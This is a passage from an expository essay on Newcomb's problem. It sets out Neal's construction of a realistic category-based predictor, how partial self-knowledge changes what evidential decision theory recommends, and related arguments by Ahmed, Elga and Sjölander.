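| First category | 800 | 40 | 760 |
| Second category | 200 | 110 | 90 |

The obvious method is to forecast whatever most people in the category do. The predictor would then correctly forecast 110 of the 150 one-boxers (73%) and 760 of the 850 two-boxers (89%). Neal wants the same accuracy for both groups, so his predictor forecasts one box for everybody in the second category and for a randomly chosen 13.9% of the first. It is then correct for 77% of each group, the highest equal accuracy possible with these categories.

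Making the two figures equal lowers overall accuracy from 87% to 77% and shrinks the gap from 0.63 to 0.54. EDT recommends taking one box with or without the random device, so the device's purpose is to keep the sums simple and satisfy the usual definition.

It can also lead to strange forecasts. Suppose only one player in ten belongs to the first category, 40% of that category take one box, and nobody else does. The highest equal accuracy is about 94%. To reach it, the predictor has to forecast one box for about 94% of the first category, although most players in that category take both.

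The predictor still has to find out how each category behaves. Asking people what they would do is unreliable, so Neal's predictor first runs fake games. It hires false witnesses to convince a sample of players that its accuracy is, say, 70%, and records what they choose. If the results would let it predict real players with 70% accuracy, it can begin the genuine games. If not, it repeats the test on a fresh sample, claiming a lower figure. Neal concedes that the search might fail, because people might become harder to predict each time the claimed accuracy falls, until only 50% was consistent with their behaviour. He thinks this unlikely, since people who trust the predictor less may take both boxes more often but needn't be less predictable.

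More detailed categories should allow better forecasts, but 20 yes-or-no facts already produce over a million combinations. The predictor could use a statistical model to estimate each person's chance of one-boxing, then sort people into a few bands by that chance.

Nobody has built this predictor, and its fake games would be expensive and dishonest, but it needs no unknown technology and is easy to imagine. It is therefore a good answer to Mackie's claim that no conceivable situation fits the story, and to the first half of Bermúdez's challenge. In the second half, Bermúdez asked how a rational player could have the right probabilities, which depends on what she knows.

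### Telling the player her category

If a player knows all the numbers in the example but not her own category, perhaps because it depends on the size of her brain, she can treat herself as a random member of the population. Her expected payoff is $770,000 from taking one box and $231,000 from taking both, so EDT recommends taking one. Neal shows that his condition holds exactly in this case. It still holds if she knows every detail of the predictor's method, including how often it forecasts one box for each category.

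She then learns which category she is in. If she is in the first, her box has a 13.9% chance of being full whatever she does, so taking one box is worth about $139,000 and taking both is worth about $140,000. If she is in the second, her box is certainly full, and she gets $1,000,000 by taking one box or $1,001,000 by taking both. EDT recommends taking both boxes in either case, so learning this one fact about herself reverses its advice.

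A player in the first category still doesn't know what the predictor forecast for her. The gap has closed because the random device, which had nothing to do with her choice, determined the rest.

A strong suspicion about her category would not be enough for EDT to recommend taking both boxes. Her choice is still evidence of her category, because 55% of people in the second category take one box and only 5% of those in the first do. If she is 99% sure she is in the second, the gap is still about 0.017, and taking one box is ahead by about $16,000. EDT recommends both boxes only when her odds of being in the second category pass about 1,740 to 1. If she thinks she is in the first, the odds must pass about 9,060 to 1. These odds are similar to those that made introspection decisive in the 1980s argument, and here most people could become that sure by looking at a medical record.

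### Half-knowing how people like her choose

People often know their own category, for example if the predictor uses age and place of birth, but they seldom know how others in it behave. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker recalled thinking at first that almost everyone would take both boxes, so a predictor could be about 90% accurate by predicting that everybody would take both. He later realised that he had been wrong about how people would choose.

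Neal works out what such a player should believe. She knows which of two categories she is in, how large each is, and that the predictor is right 70% of the time about each choice. Her reasoning runs as follows:

1. She starts by treating every pair of one-boxing rates for the two categories as equally likely.
2. She discards the pairs that would not let the predictor reach 70%. These include all those in which the two categories behave much alike.
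3. She supposes that she takes one box, which makes it more likely that her category contains many one-boxers. Supposing that she takes both has the opposite effect.
4. For each remaining pair, she works out how often the predictor must forecast one box for her category. The average, weighted by how likely the pairs now are, is her chance of a full box.

If the categories are the same size, she should still expect a 70% chance that the predictor is right, whichever choice she makes. If one category has 80% of the players and the other 20%, that chance is 71.7% for a player in the larger category and 63.1% for one in the smaller. The predictor can do badly with a small category and still be right 70% of the time overall, so a player in a small category has some reason to doubt it.

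Neal repeats the calculation for players with other starting beliefs. In the most extreme case, the player belongs to the smaller of the two categories. She expects about 28% of the larger category and 40% of her own to take one box, though she is very unsure of both figures. When she learns that the predictor is right 70% of the time, she infers that the categories differ sharply and that hers is probably the one with more one-boxers. She therefore expects the predictor to have forecast one box for her, whatever she does. She thinks the predictor is 76.9% likely to be right if she takes one box and 28.7% likely if she takes both.

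| What the player knows | Accuracy if she takes one | Accuracy if she takes both | Gap | Value of one box | Value of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not her category | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.400 | $700,000 | $301,000 |
| She is in the 80% category | 0.717 | 0.717 | 0.434 | $717,000 | $284,000 |
| She is in the 20% category | 0.631 | 0.631 | 0.262 | $631,000 | $370,000 |
| She is in the 20% category and expects more one-boxers there | 0.769 | 0.287 | 0.056 | $769,000 | $714,000 |
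| Her category, and that the predictor forecasts one box for 70% of it | 0.700 | 0.300 | 0 | $700,000 | $701,000 |

The fourth player fails the condition because, for her, the predictor is worse than a coin toss at spotting two-boxers. Yet her gap is 56 times the minimum for EDT to recommend one box, and taking one box has an expected value $55,000 higher than taking both. Hers is the smallest gap in Neal's tables of partial knowledge, so EDT recommends one box to every player in them. By his definition, many of these players are not quite in a Newcomb problem, but EDT and CDT still give conflicting advice to all of them.

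A short formula shows what would close the gap. Let *q* be the share of her category who take one box and *p* the share for whom the predictor forecasts one. She may be unsure of both. Let *m* be her average estimate of *q*. Then:

- chance of a full box if she takes one: (average of *p* × *q*) / *m*
- chance of a full box if she takes both: (average of *p* × (1 − *q*)) / (1 − *m*)
- gap: covariance of *p* and *q* / (*m*(1 − *m*))

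The covariance is the average of *p* × *q* minus the product of the two averages, and measures how much *p* and *q* rise and fall together. It is zero if the player knows either of them exactly. So the gap is zero for a player who knows how often people in her category take one box, even if she has no idea what the predictor forecasts for them. Her own choice could be evidence about the forecast only by being evidence about how often people like her take one box, which she already knows.

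### When ignorance is even

The 70% figure did not change when the two categories were the same size. Neal proves that this happens whenever all the categories are equally large and the player's starting beliefs would be the same if the categories swapped places in rotation. By symmetry, she must then trust the predictor equally whichever category she is in. Her trust averaged over the categories has to be R, so it is R in each of them, and learning her category does not change it.

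The sizes don't have to be equal if she doesn't know them and her beliefs about them are symmetrical too. Suppose she knows that one category has 60% of the players and the other 40%, but not which is which. Once she learns her own label, she should think it 60% likely that she is in the larger category. The calculation gives 72.7% trust for the larger category and 66.0% for the smaller, and the weighted average is 70% again. This could easily happen in practice, because few people know what share of the population has high blood pressure, plays tennis and read the *Iliad* at school.

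Another of his results concerns a player who has no idea whether one-boxing or two-boxing is more common, meaning her starting beliefs would be unchanged if the two swapped places. She should trust the predictor equally for both choices, though not necessarily at the published figure.

Few real labels are this uninformative, since a philosophy student will usually have some opinion about philosophy students. But these results give the conditions under which the published accuracy applies exactly, and a case can depart quite far from those conditions without changing EDT's advice.

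### Knowing what the predictor does not

Every player also has private knowledge, which Neal regards as the biggest threat to his condition. One player may have had an unusual religious upbringing that she thinks still affects her reasoning. Another may think of a clever argument for taking both boxes and doubt that any predictor could have foreseen it.

To model this, he divides players a second time, by facts that the predictor doesn't use, such as whether the player has developed a headache while deliberating. If half of all players have the trait and the predictor's two categories are also equal in size, a player should still expect a 70% accurate predictor to be right 70% of the time. If only one in five has the trait, those who do should expect the predictor to be right 56.2% of the time, and everyone else 73.5%.

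Even the unusual player has a gap of 0.124. Taking one box is worth $562,000 to her, and taking both is worth $439,000. Her trust of 56.2% also depends on assuming that people without her trait provide no evidence about people with it. In other runs, Neal drops this assumption and lets the player be unsure how common each trait is. Her trust then stays between about 64% and 74%.

A trait that almost nobody shares with her would do more damage. If we assume that other people are no guide, the gap shrinks towards zero as the trait becomes rarer, because people like her make up almost none of the predictor's data. Greater accuracy limits the damage. A predictor that is right 90% of the time could be wrong about every member of a group containing one player in ten, but if it is right 99.99% of the time, that group can contain at most one player in 10,000. The predictor can also keep its categories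 secret, or use narrow ones in which her odd trait may be common.

Neal argues that a rational person can have the probabilities Bermúdez asked about even if she knows the method, her profession and her state of mind, as long as she doesn't also know how people like her tend to choose. This seems a sufficient answer. He admits that his condition is hard to guarantee for real players, with all their memories and moods, but the conflict between EDT and CDT doesn't require such an exact guarantee.

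### One forecast for everybody

Neal then describes a predictor that cannot tell people apart. If it estimates that more than half of a population takes one box, it fills the box for every player; otherwise it leaves the box empty. He calls this the impersonal Newcomb problem.

Suppose the population is the adults of Toronto. A player learns from a trusted source that either 80% of them take one box or 20% do, and she thinks the two equally likely. If she regards herself as a typical Torontonian, her choice matches the majority's with probability 0.8. Taking one box then has an expected value of $800,000, and taking both has an expected value of $201,000. EDT recommends taking one box, as it would if the predictor judged each player individually with 80% accuracy.

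The taunt "Why ain'cha rich?" now fails, because the two-boxers in Toronto are always $1,000 richer than the one-boxers. Either everybody's box contains the million or nobody's does. People who take both boxes expect to be poor and people who take one expect to be rich, because each person treats their own choice as a sign of what the majority does.

An evidentialist could repeat the taunt by looking at more than one city. Take two cities with 1,000 players each:

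| | One-boxers | Each wins | Two-boxers | Each wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City where most take one | 800 | $1,000,000 | 200 | $1,001,000 |
| City where most take both | 200 | $0 | 800 | $1,000 |
| Average over both cities | | $800,000 | | $201,000 |

One-boxers are poorer in each city but much richer on average, because more of them live in the lucky city. Taking one box doesn't move a player there, so the comparison within her own city seems the better guide to what she should do. The averages do show that EDT's figures accurately forecast what people like her will win.

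In this version, very little knowledge is enough to change EDT's advice. Suppose the player sees a fair sample of other Torontonians choose. Each one-boxer she sees multiplies her odds that the boxes are full by four, and each two-boxer divides them by four. Once she has seen five more one-boxers than two-boxers, her odds are 1,024 to 1, and EDT still favours taking one box by about $2,600. With a lead of six, her odds are 4,096 to 1, and EDT favours taking both by about $85. If 80% of the city takes one box, a sample of ten people will typically give her a lead of six.

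Neal therefore advises against using a class of students who all know each other. He suggests a population like Canadians who bought a can of tomato soup in the past week, whose choices nobody is likely to have an opinion about.

### The case for taking both boxes

The impersonal problem is one step in an argument meant to lead evidentialists from smoking to two-boxing. Neal starts with the smoking lesion, where almost everybody agrees that the woman should smoke. He then changes the case so that everyone wants to smoke and knows that smoking is harmless even though smokers get more cancer. The lesion causes cancer and makes people more likely to use a decision rule that recommends smoking. There is no craving to notice, so EDT seems to recommend abstaining. Neal thinks smoking is as clearly right as before, and that the same causal reasoning supports two-boxing in the impersonal problem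 and then in the usual one.

Ahmed and Eells had both dismissed lesions of this kind. Ahmed argued that a lesion that causes smoking must also cause it among people who have never heard of the lesion. Those people would make the same choice under EDT and CDT, so the lesion must work through their desires. Neal replies by supposing that everyone has heard of it. Eells held that a lesion cannot affect which decision rule a rational person uses. Neal points out that this requires people who never make mistakes about decision theory, and that such people are rare, as decades of argument over Newcomb's problem have shown.

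The case is coherent, but an evidentialist can reject the argument's first step. In the usual story, the woman has already learned from her craving what she would learn from smoking, but in the new one she has no such evidence before she chooses. An evidentialist who smokes in the usual case and abstains in the new one is responding to that difference, and may reasonably deny that our intuitions about the usual case carry over.

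Neal's other argument is that a player who knew every detail of what links her choice to the forecast would take both boxes. In a town of Norwegians and Italians, for example, the link might involve church, library books, family or skill at bowling. Taking both is better whatever the link is, so she should take both without knowing what it is. The philosopher John Pollock made a similar argument in 2010, with a gene as the link. A player who had taken a genetic test would take both boxes whatever the result, so she should take both without the test.

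Ahmed answered that the test changes the problem. Before it, her act is a sign of what is in the box. Afterwards it isn't, so different acts can be rational at the two times. The worked example with 77% accuracy shows what this disagreement amounts to:

| | One box | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Value if she is in the first category | $139,000 | $140,000 |
| Value if she is in the second category | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
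| Chance that she is in the second, under EDT | 73% | 11% |
| Expected value under EDT | $770,000 | $231,000 |
| Chance that she is in the second, under CDT | 20% | 20% |
| Expected value under CDT | $311,000 | $312,000 |

Taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more in either category. EDT recommends taking one only because the chance it assigns to being in the second category changes with the act. Ahmed is right that this is consistent, and that Pollock assumes the chance should stay the same. But if the categories depend on brain size, the player's choice does not affect which one she is in, and it is hard to see why she should give up $1,000 to make the better category look more likely. Two-boxing is easier to accept against this predictor than against Omega, whose method could be almost anything.

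Neal notes that *functional decision theory* has no clear answer here. Because the predictor doesn't compute the player's decision function, the theory seems to recommend taking both boxes. That would defeat the claim that following the theory makes players richer in Newcomb's problem. The theory might still recommend taking one box if the player imagined that earlier players had used the same function and would also have chosen differently if she did, but Neal finds this extravagant.

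*Two-boxing is irrational* criticizes two-boxing on other grounds. It argues that once a player expects to take both boxes, she has no intelligible aim that would justify it, and can say only that she wants more than she would get by taking one. Her answer makes some sense, because she expects the opaque box to be empty, can see $1,000 in the other, and would like to have it.

### Whose intuitions need explaining?

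Shafir and Tversky found that some people cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma when they don't know what the other prisoner did, but would betray him if they knew, whether he had cooperated or not. They called this quasi-magical thinking. Neal suggests that it also explains why people take one box in Newcomb's problem, where a player can hardly picture all the possible links between her choice and the forecast.

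*Newcomb University* (Elga 2020), a short play, gives reason for caution about relying on intuitions from a single story. Professor Causey, who follows CDT, works in a building with unusual electrical outlets. Each scans the brain of anyone who approaches. If it predicts that the person will touch it, it shocks them if they do and gives a slightly worse shock if they don't. If it predicts that they won't, it gives no shock either way and plays a pleasant tune if touched. Touching is better whichever prediction the outlet has made, so Causey touches every outlet and gets a shock every time, while people who walk past are never shocked.

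Professor Evidentia, who follows EDT, wants to spare a visitor from shocks. Last week, a device predicted whether Evidentia would give the visitor one shock today. If it predicted that she wouldn't, it gave the visitor 20 shocks then. Evidentia therefore prepares to shock the visitor, since doing so would be excellent evidence that the visitor escaped the 20.

Both professors seem to be behaving absurdly, but they face the same problem apart from inessential details. Elga concludes that at least one of these intuitions must be misleading, and that defenders of each theory should explain why the intuitions against it are tempting. They may be tempting because readers don't fully believe the story. Readers may suspect that the outlets are ordinary, and if Causey suspected this strongly enough, under CDT he should leave them alone. Neal attempts to explain the intuitions by appealing to quasi-magical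 thinking. Evidentialists can offer an explanation too. Readers may find it hard to forget that the visitor remembers last week, and Evidentia would put the stun gun away if she knew what the visitor knows.

Evidentia puts her fingers in her ears when the visitor tries to tell her. Whatever she heard, she would see no point in giving the shock, and she regards that as bad news about last week. EDT therefore leads her to refuse free information. Unlike the agent who wears a blindfold in front of transparent boxes, she cannot gain by influencing the forecast, because the device made it a week ago.

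Neal describes the opposite problem. In the case of the lesion that affects people's decision rule, he thinks EDT would recommend paying to learn whether one has it, and then smoking whatever the answer. Whether EDT recommends paying depends on what paying is a sign of. For example, suppose a player faces an 80% accurate predictor and starts at even odds that her box is full. Taking one box is worth $800,000 to her. For $500 she can learn her gene, after which she will take both boxes. If only people who tend to take one box would pay, then paying is as good a sign of a full box as one-boxing is, and it is worth $800,500. If paying is no sign of anything, it is worth $500,500, and she should turn the test down even if it is free.

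Paying is better only if the box is at least 79.95% likely to be full when she pays. Neal assumes that very few players get the offer, so nobody would have a record of what payers find in their boxes. EDT is therefore more likely to recommend refusing. Either way, under EDT the value of a test depends on what taking it would reveal about her. CDT avoids this by recommending both boxes whether or not she has the result.

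### Teaching a theory and informing a player

Sjölander, writing two months before Neal, asked instead which theory a policy-maker should teach. If the predictor samples a population, the answer depends on when the teaching happens.

If the predictor has already sampled the people of Toronto and fixed its forecast, teaching them all CDT makes each of them $1,000 richer than teaching them EDT would. If the lessons come before the sampling, CDT produces two-boxers who find the opaque box empty and win $1,000 each, while EDT produces one-boxers who win $1 million each, as long as they don't learn that everyone else has had the same lessons. If they do learn this, they know the opaque boxes are full, so their choices are no longer evidence about the contents, and EDT recommends taking both boxes. Sjölander's model doesn't cover this case directly, because it treats players as acting independently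 and leaves interactions between them for later work.

He also considers teaching people to choose at random. The best policy may be to take both boxes with some probability, set at the point where raising it slightly would lose as much in missed millions as it gained in extra thousands. For example, suppose that when people take both with probability *t*, the predictor forecasts two boxes with probability *t*². The best value of *t* is then 0.0005, and players average 25 cents more than they would by always taking one box.

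The two accounts differ more seriously over whether what a player learns about herself can change what EDT recommends. Sjölander defines EDT by the average payoff, across the whole population, to those who choose each act. A player in the worked example who learns her category therefore still compares $770,000 with $231,000 and takes one box. Neal uses the more usual definition, under which she considers everything she knows, including her category, and so takes both boxes.

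Sjölander proposes personal decision theory for players who use what they know about themselves. Under this theory, each agent chooses the act with the highest expected payoff for her, rather than the act with the highest average payoff across the population. He proves that it does at least as well as any other theory when agents' beliefs are correct and the theory they follow affects their payoff only through their acts. The second condition fails in Newcomb's problem if the predictor can detect which theory a player follows. The first requires a great deal of knowledge. A player whose beliefs about her own payoffs were entirely correct would know whether the opaque box was full, and EDT as usually defined would then recommend taking both boxes, as CDT does.
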